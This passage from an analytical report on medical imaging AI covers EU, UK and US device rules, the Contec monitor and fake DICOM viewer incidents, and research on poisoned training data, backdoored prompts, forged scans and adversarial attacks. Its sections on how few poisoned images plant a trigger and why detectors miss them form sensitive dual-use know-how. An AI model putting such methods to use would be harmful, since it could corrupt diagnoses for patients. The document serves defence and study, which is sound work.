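MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, argues that the MDR already has rigorous requirements for safety and performance, and that a second set adds paperwork and delay without making patients safer. Its paper *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps detect cancer in tissue samples. The software's maker must already prove clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, so a separate assessment of the AI would repeat the work.

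This overstates the problem. Under the AI Act, the notified body checks the AI requirements for such a product as part of the MDR assessment, not in a separate one, and the maker can keep one set of technical documents. The complaint about uncertainty is better founded, because makers have to prepare for requirements whose standards are unfinished. Some told St John Lynch and colleagues that they had abandoned work on the AI Act.

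Opponents of the move argue that the two laws cover different risks. Palmieri and Nolte cite joint guidance in which the MDCG and the AI Board acknowledge that the MDR does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. They argue that without the Act, patients may lose systematic checks for bias between groups, and clinicians may get instructions that explain little about automation bias or drift. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) also objects to keeping the high-risk label while removing most of the duties that go with it.

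A notified body can already ask about training data, because a biased detector may be unsafe under the MDR too. How thoroughly it asks depends on the assessor, whereas Article 10 would require every maker to answer. The gap is wider for clinics, since device law contains little that could replace Article 26. The Bundesärztekammer (2026), the German Medical Association, wants legislators to drop the move or to copy both the high-risk requirements and Article 26 into the MDR. It also warns of a period in which the old duties no longer apply and the new ones do not yet exist. Copying the text before moving the devices would give industry its single framework and avoid such a period.

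### Britain's rules

Great Britain did not adopt the MDR. Its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 derive from older EU directives, under which diagnostic software can fall in class I or IIa. Makers certify their own class I products, so a nodule detector sold only in Britain might reach clinics without an outside check. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has proposed moving much of this software into higher classes. In practice, many products arrive with European certificates, because Britain will accept MDR-compliant devices until at least 30 June 2030.

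The rules for products already on sale are closer to the EU's. Since 16 June 2025, manufacturers have had to run a planned surveillance system in Great Britain and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner in the most serious cases. Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act, so its device rules have no equivalent of Article 10's data requirements or Article 15's list of attacks. Northern Ireland follows the MDR.

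## US cybersecurity rules and the Contec patient monitor

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B, on cybersecurity, to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on medical devices. It covers applications manufacturers have filed since 29 March 2023. The section is less than a page long. The FDA recommends ways to meet it in much longer guidance, most recently issued on 3 February 2026. Two incidents from early 2025, involving a bedside monitor and a fake image viewer, give some idea of which measures would work in practice.

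### Which products the law covers

The U.S. Code section *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* applies to any "cyber device", meaning a device that includes software validated, installed or authorised by its manufacturer, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

In its February 2026 guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, the FDA interprets the internet condition broadly, including devices that someone could connect by accident as well as those the manufacturer meant to be online. A network or cloud connection, Bluetooth, or a USB port used for servicing is enough. Software that runs on a hospital's own server and detects brain bleeds therefore meets the condition even if the hospital blocks its internet access, because it receives scans over a network.

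Almost all imaging AI now submitted for 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval must therefore comply with section 524B. The section generally does not apply to older products, such as the version of ContaCT that the FDA authorised in 2018, until a change requires a new application, though the FDA keeps its general powers over their safety. It also does not apply to a hospital that runs open-source models on its own server, because the hospital files no application.

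The same reasoning applies to devices exempt from 510(k) review. Section 524B's duties fall on companies that submit an application, so if the FDA had granted Harrison.ai's petition, manufacturers could probably have sold the exempted products without meeting them. The FDA's security recommendations would still have applied, but they are not binding.

### What the law requires and what the FDA recommends

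| Subject | Section 524B requires | The FDA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found after sale | A plan to monitor, identify and address them in a reasonable time, with a procedure for coordinating disclosure | Naming the staff responsible, the sources they will watch and the timetable for patches |
| Security of the device and related systems | Processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security | A threat model, architecture views, security tests, signed software and logs |
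| Patches | Regular patches for known unacceptable flaws, and patches as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks | Tracking how many flaws the manufacturer fixes and how long the fixes take to reach devices |
| Software bill of materials (SBOM) | A list of the product's software components, for the FDA | A machine-readable list with support dates, which clinics also receive |

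A manufacturer may depart from the FDA's recommendations, for example by skipping a penetration test, but it must still convince the agency that the product is secure. If the evidence is inadequate, the FDA can find that the device is not substantially equivalent to its predicate and refuse clearance. The FDA gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. After clearance, failing to maintain the required processes or provide the required patches is a prohibited act under the law.

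The time a patch takes to reach hospitals matters as much as the time it takes to write. If a manufacturer fixes a flaw in 30 days and hospitals take another 60 days to install the fix, patients are exposed for 90 days. The FDA suggests that manufacturers record both periods.

### Threat models and architecture views

A threat model is a structured account of what an attacker could reach, change or disable in a system, and of how each risk is controlled. The FDA wants it to cover the whole system, including suppliers, installation, maintenance and disposal. The agency recommends assuming that an attacker already controls the hospital network and can alter, block or replay messages.

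Such an attacker might target the brain-bleed detector by changing a CT scan on its way from the PACS, blocking an alert or resending an old result. The manufacturer could guard against these attacks by having the server and the PACS authenticate each other, giving each message a number that is valid only once, and warning staff when results stop arriving.

Engineers usually rate a safety risk by how likely and how severe the harm is. Past data cannot show how likely an attack is, so the FDA recommends rating how easily someone could exploit a weakness. A software error that affects one scan in 100,000 by chance may be tolerable. But an attacker who learns which feature of the scan causes the error can trigger it every time.

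The FDA also asks for at least four architecture views, which combine diagrams with explanations of how the system's parts connect.

| View | What it would show for the brain-bleed detector |
|---|---|
| Global system | Its links to the PACS, specialists' phones, the update server and any cloud service |
| Multi-patient harm | How the manufacturer limits the damage if someone replaces the model on a server that many hospitals share |
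| Updatability and patchability | The path of a new model from the manufacturer to the hospital, including equipment that the manufacturer does not control |
| Security use cases | How the software stays secure while it receives a scan, sends an alert or restarts |

The multi-patient view is particularly relevant to cloud-based imaging AI because a tampered model could affect every patient whose scan it analyzes, rather than one patient at a time as a radiologist's mistake does.

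### Third-party software and the SBOM

The brain-bleed detector might contain a commercial operating system, an open-source library for reading DICOM files and a deep-learning framework. Each may depend on further components from other suppliers. An SBOM lists them all, so if someone discovers a flaw in the DICOM library, the manufacturer can quickly identify which of its products use that library.

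The FDA also recommends that manufacturers state whether the supplier still maintains each component and when support will end. The manufacturer should also report all known vulnerabilities, assess their risks and explain how it controls them. It should eliminate from the design any vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists in a public catalogue. If a supplier may stop supporting a component, the manufacturer needs a plan to update or replace it.

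Section 524B requires the manufacturer to give the SBOM to the FDA but doesn't require sharing it with users. The FDA recommends making it available to users and keeping it up to date, but a clinic that wants to be sure of getting it should require it in the purchase contract.

Even a complete SBOM does not show whether the manufacturer uses the listed components safely. Comparing it with a vulnerability database reveals only flaws that someone has already reported. This comparison will not reveal malicious code in the manufacturer's own program, and it may miss a component that someone altered without changing its name or version.

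Section 524B refers to software components but does not mention training data, which leaves another gap for imaging AI. Two versions of the brain-bleed detector could have identical SBOMs even if the manufacturer trained one on falsified scans.

### Security tests

The FDA recommends four main types of security test:

- Requirements tests check that the manufacturer has built each planned security feature.
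- Threat mitigation tests check that the controls in the threat model work, including under heavy network traffic.
- Vulnerability tests look for weaknesses in the software, such as known flaws, fixed passwords or minor faults that an attacker could combine.
- Penetration tests have skilled people try to break into the product.

Vulnerability testing includes fuzz testing, in which testers feed the software large numbers of malformed inputs. For imaging AI, one input might be a DICOM file whose header specifies an image of 512 by 512 pixels but which contains only half the data. If the software fails to reject the file, it may crash, delaying alerts for every patient in the queue, or give an attacker a way in.

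Penetration tests vary more in quality because they depend on the testers. The FDA therefore asks for details of the testers' expertise and independence, the scope and length of the test, the methods used and the findings. A two-day attempt on the login page, for example, would reveal little about the security of the update server. If an outside company ran the test, the manufacturer should submit the original report.

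The manufacturer does not have to fix every flaw before sale, but it should justify any delay and say when the fix will come. The FDA also recommends testing after release at intervals that suit the risk, such as once a year.

### Signed software and logs

A digital signature lets a device check where an update came from and whether anyone has changed it. The manufacturer calculates a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. The device checks the signature with the matching public key. The FDA recommends that devices reject unsigned updates, check software again before running it, and generally block downgrades to older, less secure versions.

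Some devices instead use a cyclic redundancy check, a code that detects accidental errors in a file. The FDA warns against relying on it for security. It will usually catch damage from electrical noise, but an attacker who changes the file can calculate a new code to match.

An imaging AI model's learned parameters may be stored in a separate file from the program. If the manufacturer signs only the program, someone could replace the model without the signature check detecting it. The FDA recommends protecting data that affect safety as well as code, which should include this file. However, a signature proves only who released the model. A manufacturer that unknowingly trained on poisoned data would still sign the faulty model, and a tampered chip could undermine the signature check itself.

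For code that is already running, the FDA recommends tools that detect or block intrusions on the device. It also recommends that devices log security events such as login attempts, changes to settings and requests to unknown addresses. The logs should go to secure storage outside the device, where an intruder cannot easily erase them. The labelling may tell the hospital how to read the logs, which network ports the product uses and which destinations it should contact, so that security staff can recognise unexpected traffic.

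### Seven risks specific to AI

The February guidance covers AI devices but focuses on software security in general. The FDA addresses AI more directly in its January 2025 draft guidance, which gives seven examples of risks that attackers could create or worsen. The imaging examples below are illustrations.

| Risk | Imaging example |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone adds falsely labelled CT scans to the training data, and the model learns to ignore small brain bleeds. |
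| Model inversion or stealing | A competitor sends thousands of mammograms to a cloud product and uses the scores to build a copy. |
| Model evasion | Someone makes small changes to a mammogram so that the model rates a cancer as harmless. |
| Data leakage | An intruder obtains patients' scans from the server that analyses them. |
| Overfitting | Forged training images make the model depend on details of one scanner, so slightly different images fool it. |
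| Model bias | Someone manipulates the training data so that the model misses more cancers in women with dense breasts. |
| Performance drift | Someone gradually changes the processing of X-rays, and the model detects fewer fractures. |

Overfitting, bias and drift usually have innocent causes, but a clinic would see the same fall in accuracy if an attacker had caused them. The right repair depends on the cause. Retraining on recent scans may help if patients or scanners have changed, but it could make the model worse if an attacker has tampered with those scans.

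The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how their security tests address the risks to the model, and sets fuzz testing and penetration testing as the minimum. Both mostly test the software around the model. A poisoned brain-bleed detector could reject every malformed file and block every attempted break-in, and still miss the bleeds it was trained to miss. Finding that fault requires testing the detector on scans with known answers, including scans that show the kind of bleed the attacker chose.

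The draft also suggests controls for particular attacks. A manufacturer could guard against poisoning by verifying the source of its data and using hashes to detect later changes, although a hash cannot reveal a label that was false from the start. It could guard against evasion by checking inputs more strictly and using adversarial training, in which the model learns from deliberately altered examples. The FDA notes that this may reduce accuracy in other ways and asks manufacturers to explain how they manage the trade-off.

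The February guidance and the AI draft fit together poorly when a manufacturer retrains a model. The February guidance lists algorithm changes as unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's architecture, structure and connections stay the same, so manufacturers can submit much less security documentation for them. This makes sense for a corrected formula, but new training data can be poisoned. The FDA could resolve this by asking for evidence of the data's source and integrity whenever a manufacturer submits a retrained model.

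### The Contec patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that displays a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and other vital signs. Its manufacturer, Contec Medical Systems, is based in China and sells to hospitals and clinics in the United States and the European Union. Other companies resell the monitor under their own names. Epsimed, for example, sells it as the MN-120.

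An outside researcher reported a vulnerability in the monitor to CISA and supplied records of unusual network traffic. While checking whether Contec had fixed the vulnerability, CISA examined three versions of the monitor's built-in software. CISA published the results in *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* on 30 January 2025.

All three versions contained a function that tried to connect to a fixed internet address and copy files from it. The address belonged to a university, not to Contec or a hospital. The monitor did not check whether the files were genuine, and it overwrote its own software without recording what had changed. Anyone who controlled that address could therefore have taken over the monitor and, for example, made it display false vital signs.

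The monitor also sent patient data to the same address. CISA tested this on a simulated network with an invented patient, and the monitor began sending data as soon as it started. The team observed attempts to connect to the university but did not observe a real monitor communicating with it.

Contec gave CISA two trial versions of a patch, in November and December 2024. In the second, Contec removed a command that switched on the network connection at startup. This did not help, because the suspicious function switched the connection back on.

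In its formal advisory, CISA listed three vulnerabilities, gave a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and warned that someone could attack all the affected monitors on a shared network at once. The FDA issued its own warning, *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), on the same day. The agency did not know of any related injuries, deaths or security incidents.

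No patch was available, so the FDA told owners to stop using the monitors' remote features. It advised hospitals that relied on remote monitoring to unplug the device and find another. Other hospitals could keep using the monitor at the bedside with the network cable unplugged and wireless connections off. If staff could not turn off the wireless connections, they were to stop using the monitor. The FDA also advised staff to watch for differences between the displayed vital signs and the patient's condition.

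### Backdoor or insecure design?

CISA thought the function was very unlikely to be an ordinary way of updating the monitor. Manufacturers normally deliver updates as packages with version numbers and verify them before installation, and this function did neither. CISA also found it odd that the software used an IP address instead of a domain name, whose registration could have identified the server's owner.

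The security company Claroty bought a monitor, examined its software and reached a different conclusion. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* notes that Contec printed the address in its manuals and told hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer, an instruction that resellers repeated. Claroty concluded that Contec had probably intended the monitors to communicate within the hospital but had carelessly chosen a public internet address. In a hospital that did not follow the instructions, the monitors would try to reach that address on the internet.

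Claroty could start the update only by pressing a button while the monitor was booting. Tenable's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2025-0626*, says an update can also be requested from the user menu. Either method would require someone at the monitor, but the patient data transmission CISA observed did not. Claroty also found no server at the address that offered files for the monitors to download, although someone could set one up later.

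Insecure design explains the published evidence better than a deliberate backdoor does. A company trying to hide a backdoor would have little reason to print the backdoor's address in the manual. Poor engineering could explain the missing checks and records as well as malice could. However, the manuals do not rule out bad intentions at Contec, and CISA kept its classification. In February 2025, CISA added a related flaw that Claroty had reported and classified it as "hidden functionality" too, as Claroty's *CVE-2025-1204* shows.

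A deliberate backdoor would give a hospital reason to look for stolen data and to distrust the manufacturer's other products. The remedy for the monitors themselves is much the same whether or not the flaw was deliberate. CISA advises owners to remove them from the network or block the addresses, and Claroty recommends replacing them unless Contec fixes the software.

### The fake DICOM viewer

In February 2025 the security company Forescout reported 29 samples of malicious software disguised as a Philips DICOM viewer, a program for opening medical images. The fake viewer installed software that gave attackers remote control of the computer, recorded keystrokes and mined cryptocurrency. Forescout linked the campaign to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group.

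Forescout did not establish how victims obtained the program. It thought the likely targets were patients, who often use such viewers to look at their own scans, and that an infected laptop could carry the infection into a hospital. The attackers imitated the Philips product, so they did not need to break into Philips or find a flaw in its viewer.

### Which measures would have worked

| Measure | Contec monitor | Fake DICOM viewer |
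|---|---|---|
| SBOM | Would not have revealed the function | Would not have revealed the fake |
| Penetration test | Probably would have found the function | Would not have helped if testers examined only the genuine viewer |
| Signed software | Would have blocked files from an outsider, but not the data leak | Would have blocked the fake on computers that run only approved publishers' software |
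| Network monitoring | Very likely would have caught the connection attempts | Might have caught the infection after it began |

A software bill of materials (SBOM) would not have revealed the problem in either case. Contec's function was in the monitor's main program, so even a complete list of components could have looked normal. The fake viewer was a separate program, so Philips's SBOM would not have listed it.

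A competent penetration tester would probably have noticed the monitor trying to reach an outside address at startup, and could also have found the address by searching the code for hard-coded ones. But a tester working for Contec might have accepted the manual's explanation, which is one reason for the FDA to ask how independent the testers are.

Signature checks would have made the monitor reject replacement files from outsiders, but Contec could still have released malicious software itself because it would have held the signing key. To guard against the fake viewer, a hospital would need to allow its computers to run software only from listed publishers. Requiring only that software be signed is weaker, since criminals can sometimes obtain or steal a signing key. Patients' home computers rarely have such restrictions.

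Network monitoring had the best chance of revealing the Contec problem, and unusual traffic led CISA to the function. A firewall that blocked all unapproved outside addresses would have stopped the data leak and any file download, even if nobody had known about the flaw. The fake viewer is a harder case because it fetched more files from a commercial cloud service that legitimate programs also use. Staff might not have noticed the traffic until the attackers controlled the computer.

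The CMS8000 reached the market around 2005, according to Englert in a magazine for hospital equipment technicians, so Section 524B came too late to apply to the original monitor. A manufacturer that submitted the same design today would have to show reasonable assurance of security and provide patches for critical flaws. But hospitals keep equipment for many years, so an inventory of older devices may protect patients sooner than the new law.

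### What carries over to imaging AI

Like these two products, an imaging AI server holds patient data and accepts updates, although neither incident involved imaging AI or an attack on a trained model. If the server's update system is poorly protected, someone could replace its model. A replaced model might be harder to notice than a tampered monitor. A nurse can check a suspicious heart rate by taking the patient's pulse, but a radiologist who sees no alert for a small brain bleed has no similarly quick way to tell whether the model is working properly.

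Moving the processing to the cloud makes network monitoring less informative, because connections to an outside server are then normal and encryption hides their contents from the hospital's security staff. The hospital can still restrict the software to addresses on the manufacturer's list, but this offers no protection if someone has compromised the manufacturer's server.

The FDA's advice to disconnect the Contec monitor would also be difficult to follow for imaging AI. A bedside monitor can display vital signs without a network, but most imaging AI cannot receive scans without one. If triage software is disconnected, the hospital can return to its usual reading order, provided everyone knows the alerts have stopped. Software that files reports without a radiologist needs a more detailed plan, because someone must take over its reading and may have to review the scans it read while it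 was unsafe.

The Contec monitor is also resold under the Epsimed name, so a hospital that searches its inventory for "Contec" might miss it. Clinics can also get imaging AI through another company's platform, so the purchasing record should name the original manufacturer, model and version as well as the seller. Otherwise, a clinic may not realise that a security warning applies to software it uses.

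## Experiments with poisoned training data and altered scans

Most evidence on attacks against trained models comes from laboratories, and the results depend heavily on what researchers assume an attacker can access. Three points of entry matter most for imaging AI.

| Where the threat enters | What the attacker must be able to do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add or relabel some of the images a model learns from | The model learns a fault, which may appear only when a particular trigger is present |
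| A pretrained model | Supply a component that a manufacturer or hospital builds on | The product inherits the fault even if the buyer's own data are sound |
| A scan before analysis | Change the image between the scanner and the software | The software, and sometimes the radiologist, reads a false picture |

The FDA's draft guidance and Article 15 of the AI Act both list data poisoning and altered inputs as threats. A tampered chip can also contain a backdoor, but finding it requires different tests.

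### Poisoned training data

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. In an imaging model, the trigger might be a small mark in the corner of the image. If some training images carry both the mark and a false label, the model learns to give that label to any image with the mark. It classifies all other images normally.

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, measured how few poisoned images it takes to plant a backdoor. Tamang poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the 4,708 training images in PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of chest X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, and trained five models at each rate. At 1%, or about 47 images, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer on 98.9% of the test images that should have received the other answer. Unpoisoned models gave the attacker's answer on 2.9% of them.

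On ordinary X-rays, the models with 1% poisoning were 86.9% accurate and the unpoisoned ones 86.6%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. At 10% poisoning, average accuracy fell to 75.6%, mainly because one of the five models reached only 46.8%. Tamang could not establish why that model did so poorly, but an accuracy test would have revealed the problem.

### Why an accuracy test passes a backdoored model

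Suppose a clinic tests a model on 2,000 images and it gets 1,800 right, an accuracy of 90%. The model has a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes its output when an image contains a certain trigger. If none of the 2,000 images contains the trigger, the backdoor has no effect on the measured accuracy, sensitivity, specificity or AUROC. Testing 20,000 images would not reveal the backdoor either if the trigger were missing from all of them.

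A trigger that turns up by chance is still easy to overlook. If two of the 2,000 images contained it and the model got both wrong as a result, accuracy would drop from 90% to 89.9%. That drop is much smaller than the margin of error, which is about 1.3 percentage points at this sample size.

Planting a backdoor can change a model's results on ordinary images, but the change may be too small to notice. In *StealthMark*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same mechanism harmlessly, to hide a mark that lets developers prove they own a model that outlines organs or lesions. In one widely used model, the trigger worked more than 95% of the time, while the scores for ordinary images fell by less than 1%. Yu and colleagues also point out that medical images naturally contain black borders, text and other marks that resemble common triggers. These marks might set off a crude backdoor by accident,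 which gives a clinic some chance of discovering it.

### Backdoors in pretrained models

Many developers adapt a foundation model instead of training their own. One method, prompt learning, leaves the large model unchanged and trains only a small set of numbers, called a prompt, to adapt it to a task. The method needs few labelled images, and the resulting file is easy to share.

*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz et al., 2026) describes two ways a backdoored prompt could reach a hospital. A dishonest service might train the prompt on the hospital's own clean data, or an attacker might post one on a public site for others to download. In both cases, the foundation model itself could be sound. Earlier research cited in the paper used such prompts to achieve attack success rates above 90% while maintaining accuracy on ordinary images.

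The new study tested whether the backdoor survives when someone uses the prompt with a different foundation model. Across four models and six datasets of chest X-rays and tissue images, it sometimes did, depending on the data and on which model the prompt came from, so switching models is not a reliable way to remove it.

Khan and colleagues had more success with a repair that trains a new prompt on a small set of clean images while pushing it away from the suspect one. This weakened the backdoor more consistently than four ways of filtering the images, such as blurring and compression, and largely preserved accuracy. Because the repair only replaces the prompt, it would not fix a foundation model that was itself poisoned.

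### Two backdoor detectors compared

Tamang mainly aimed to find the poisoned images after training. The study combined two established detectors that both examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an image.

Spectral signature analysis finds the direction in which the activations of training images with the same label vary most, and treats images far out along that direction as suspicious. Activation clustering splits the images with one label into two groups and flags the smaller group if it contains no more than 35% of them. The combined score gives equal weight to an image's rank in the spectral signature analysis and whether activation clustering flagged it.

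For comparison, Tamang repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles with 50,000 training images.

| Images | Share poisoned | Backdoor success | Spectral analysis, AUROC | Clustering, poisoned images caught | Combined, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
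| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100.0% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| Photographs | 1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| Photographs | 5% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| Photographs | 10% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0.0% | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, the combination outperformed spectral analysis at every rate. But clustering alone caught almost all the poisoned images, and the study does not show that adding spectral analysis improves on it. In one run with 235 poisoned X-rays, clustering found all 235, while a stricter rule requiring both detectors to flag an image found 145. Neither produced a false alarm in that run.

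Clustering also raised no false alarms in the five runs on unpoisoned X-rays. On unpoisoned photographs, it raised none in three runs but flagged 1,731 (3.5%) and 1,499 (3.0%) of the 50,000 images in the other two. The runs differed only in their random starting point, and Tamang has no explanation for the result.

Both detectors failed on the photographs at 10% poisoning, although the backdoor worked almost perfectly. The likely reason for clustering's failure is simple arithmetic. If *p* is the share of the whole training set that the attacker poisoned, and *q* is the share that originally had the target label, then the poisoned share of the images with that label is

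p / (p + q).

Each type of photograph made up 10% of the set, so the poisoned images became 50% of their group (0.10 / 0.20). This was above the detector's 35% limit, so it did not flag them. Among the X-rays, the poisoned images made up only 28% of their group. These shares do not explain why the performance of spectral analysis also fell almost to the level of guessing.

These tools are for manufacturers, because they require the training images and access to the model's internals, and a clinic normally has neither. They may also work less well on real products than these results suggest, because the trigger was a plain white square on tiny images, and Tamang did not test triggers designed to evade detection.

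### How many poisoned images are enough?

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) claim in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health AI system, however large its training set. This is much simplified. They reviewed 41 security studies and constructed eight attack scenarios but ran no attacks themselves, and their figures rest on very different kinds of evidence.

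| Estimate | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 100–500 poisoned images give a success rate of 70–95% in common imaging models | Experiments, mostly on everyday photographs |
| The number of poisoned samples matters, not their share of the data | Experiments, largely with language models |
| An insider adds 250–300 images to a million and makes a pneumonia detector miss disease in one group of patients | A constructed scenario |
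| One poisoned foundation model affects 50–200 institutions | A constructed scenario |
| Discovery takes 6–12 months, or longer | Expert judgement; other passages give 6–24 months and 12–24 months or more |

If the second estimate holds for medical images, a large dataset offers little protection. A set of 250 poisoned images is 2.5% of 10,000 but only 0.025% of a million, too small a share to stand out in a routine quality check. So few images may be enough because clean images do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the model's response to it. Abtahi and colleagues instead argue that a model typically goes through its training data three to five times, so 250 images influence it 750 to 1,250 times. That repetition does not set the poisoned images apart, because the clean images are repeated equally often.

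Tamang's result supports the claim that a small number of poisoned images can be enough, since about 47 sufficed. It does not show that dataset size is irrelevant, which would require adding the same number of poisoned images to X-ray sets of different sizes.

In the pneumonia scenario, the trigger is a characteristic of the patients, so the attacker would not need to mark any scans later. Staff might also mistake the resulting errors for a familiar disparity in care. However, this backdoor is easier to find than one triggered by a mark in the corner of a scan, because real patients set it off. A test with enough people from the affected group would show the low sensitivity, which is another reason to ask for results by subgroup.

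As a defence, the analysis proposes running models from several manufacturers on the same scans and investigating any group of patients for whom the models begin to disagree more often. This is sensible because separate models are unlikely to share a backdoor unless they are built on the same foundation model. Nobody has yet validated the system in clinical use or worked out how many extra alerts it would create.

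### The 2019 experiment with lung scans

Altering a scan requires no access to the model. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that could add signs of lung cancer to CT scans or remove them. It used a generative adversarial network, in which one model creates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training the first model against the second makes its fakes more convincing.

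Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 complete scans without knowing that some were fake. The team also tested a cancer detection model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017.

| Type of scan | Radiologists' errors | Software's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added (30 scans) | Reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings | Reported cancer in all 30 |
| Cancer removed (30 scans) | Missed the patient's cancer in 81 of 90 readings | Missed it in 26 of 30 |
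| Unaltered, with cancer (10 scans) | Missed it in 1 of 30 readings | None |
| Unaltered, without cancer (10 scans) | None | None |

The radiologists' near-perfect results on unaltered scans show that they were competent and that the forgeries caused their errors. They judged that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist noticed anything odd, some noise near where a cancer had been edited out of a scan.

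The team then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans. They recognised 2 of 30 removals and wrongly suspected a removal in 5 of 23 untouched areas. They did better with added cancers, telling fake from real with 61% accuracy. Only one radiologist examined scans made with an older technique, which pastes a ready-made tumour into a scan. That radiologist identified all ten fakes but also mistook three of the ten real scans for fakes.

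The experiment was small, and three-quarters of the scans in the first round were altered, far more than any hospital would see. The radiologists also had only the scans to examine. In practice, a biopsy might show that a cancer added to a scan was fake before treatment began, although the patient would already have had a serious scare. Removing a cancer from a scan is more dangerous because a patient who appears healthy may have no further tests.

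The attack required access to the hospital's network. With the hospital's permission, the team placed a device inside the network, where scans were travelling unencrypted.

The software correctly recognised what the false image showed, so a more accurate cancer detector would not have helped. Mirsky and colleagues recommend encrypting the connections between scanners and the PACS, and having the scanner digitally sign each scan so that the viewer can detect any later change, whatever tool the attacker used. The DICOM standard already supports signatures, but the team had never seen a PACS that used them.

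### Fake images since 2019

*MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that general image editors that follow written instructions can now add or remove lesions in real scans, so forging a scan no longer requires a purpose-built network. The team collected about 90,000 realistic edits covering 19 conditions to train and test detectors.

Radiologists also have difficulty detecting wholly artificial images. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them fake. When the researchers showed them images from ChatGPT without revealing the purpose, only 41% of the radiologists noticed that some were artificial. Once they knew that fakes were included, they classified an average of 75% of the images correctly, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. More experienced radiologists did no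 better. These results are not directly comparable with the 2019 figures, because a wholly artificial X-ray may contain more clues than a real scan with one altered spot.

The detector in *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) outperformed human experts at detecting fakes from twelve image generators across several types of scan. However, a detector may learn the traces left by the generators in its training data and then miss fakes from a new generator.

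Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *HexMIL*, tested whether a detector trained on CT scans altered by one generator works on scans altered by others. Their method beat existing detectors by about 0.09 in AUROC. They also note that an earlier detector, which learned without labelled fakes, works well for added lesions but struggles with removed ones, because the filled-in area looks much like healthy tissue. This is a serious weakness because removals are the forgeries most likely to leave a sick patient untreated.

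### Changes too small to see

An adversarial attack targets only the software. The attacker changes many pixels very slightly, in a pattern calculated to push the model towards the wrong answer, but the scan looks the same to a radiologist. The most effective attacks depend on detailed knowledge of the model, which outsiders have for open-source software but may not have for a commercial product.

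*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, October 2026) describes a simple way to detect such changes. The method adds a little random noise to the image and runs the model again. On an ordinary image, the score barely moves. On an attacked image, the noise tends to disrupt the attacker's pattern, and the score moves back towards the original answer. The method repeats this eight times, takes the median and raises an alarm if the change exceeds a threshold.

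They tested four attacks on three models, each with chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. On average, the method caught 94.8% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean images. The paper's headline figure of 99.8% is the best single result, for one attack on one model with brain scans. The worst was 81.7%, on retinal photographs.

These figures leave out attacks that failed to change the model's answer. When the researchers included failed attacks for one model, counting all 624 chest X-rays in the test set, detection fell to 86.1%. Missing a failed attack does no immediate harm to the patient, but a hospital would still want to know that someone was tampering with its scans.

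False alarms would be a bigger problem in daily use. If an attacker altered one scan in 10,000, the detector would probably catch it but would also flag about 300 untouched scans. A hospital could respond to each alarm by requesting a second, independent reading instead of opening a security investigation.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska state that nobody can design an attack to get around their method, but they did not test this. They criticise a rival detector for being vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it, so their own method should be tested against such attackers too. The method is also unlikely to expose a forged tumour like those in the 2019 experiment, because faint noise would not remove the tumour.

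### Would an attacker bother?

A criminal who wants money from a hospital can encrypt its files and demand a ransom, which puts immediate pressure on the hospital and requires no knowledge of radiology or machine learning. Many backdoor attacks are harder because the attacker must first corrupt the model and later put the trigger into a patient's scan. Someone who can alter scans inside the hospital could forge signs of disease without using a backdoor.

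The usual reply is that hidden errors last longer. A hospital knows about a ransomware attack once it receives the ransom demand, but a poisoned model may go on missing disease until someone notices a pattern. For example, ransomware that stops a department for ten days, at 100 scans a day, delays 1,000 scans. A faulty model that wrongly clears one scan in 1,000 affects about 37 patients a year in the same department. That is far fewer, but the hospital knows whose scans were delayed and can read them later, while it does not know which patients the model wrongly cleared.

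It is uncertain how long such an error would last, because the estimates of months or years are expert judgement. Abtahi and colleagues also state that their scenarios are not documented incidents. The objection is therefore strong for an individual clinic, and protection against ransomware should come first there.

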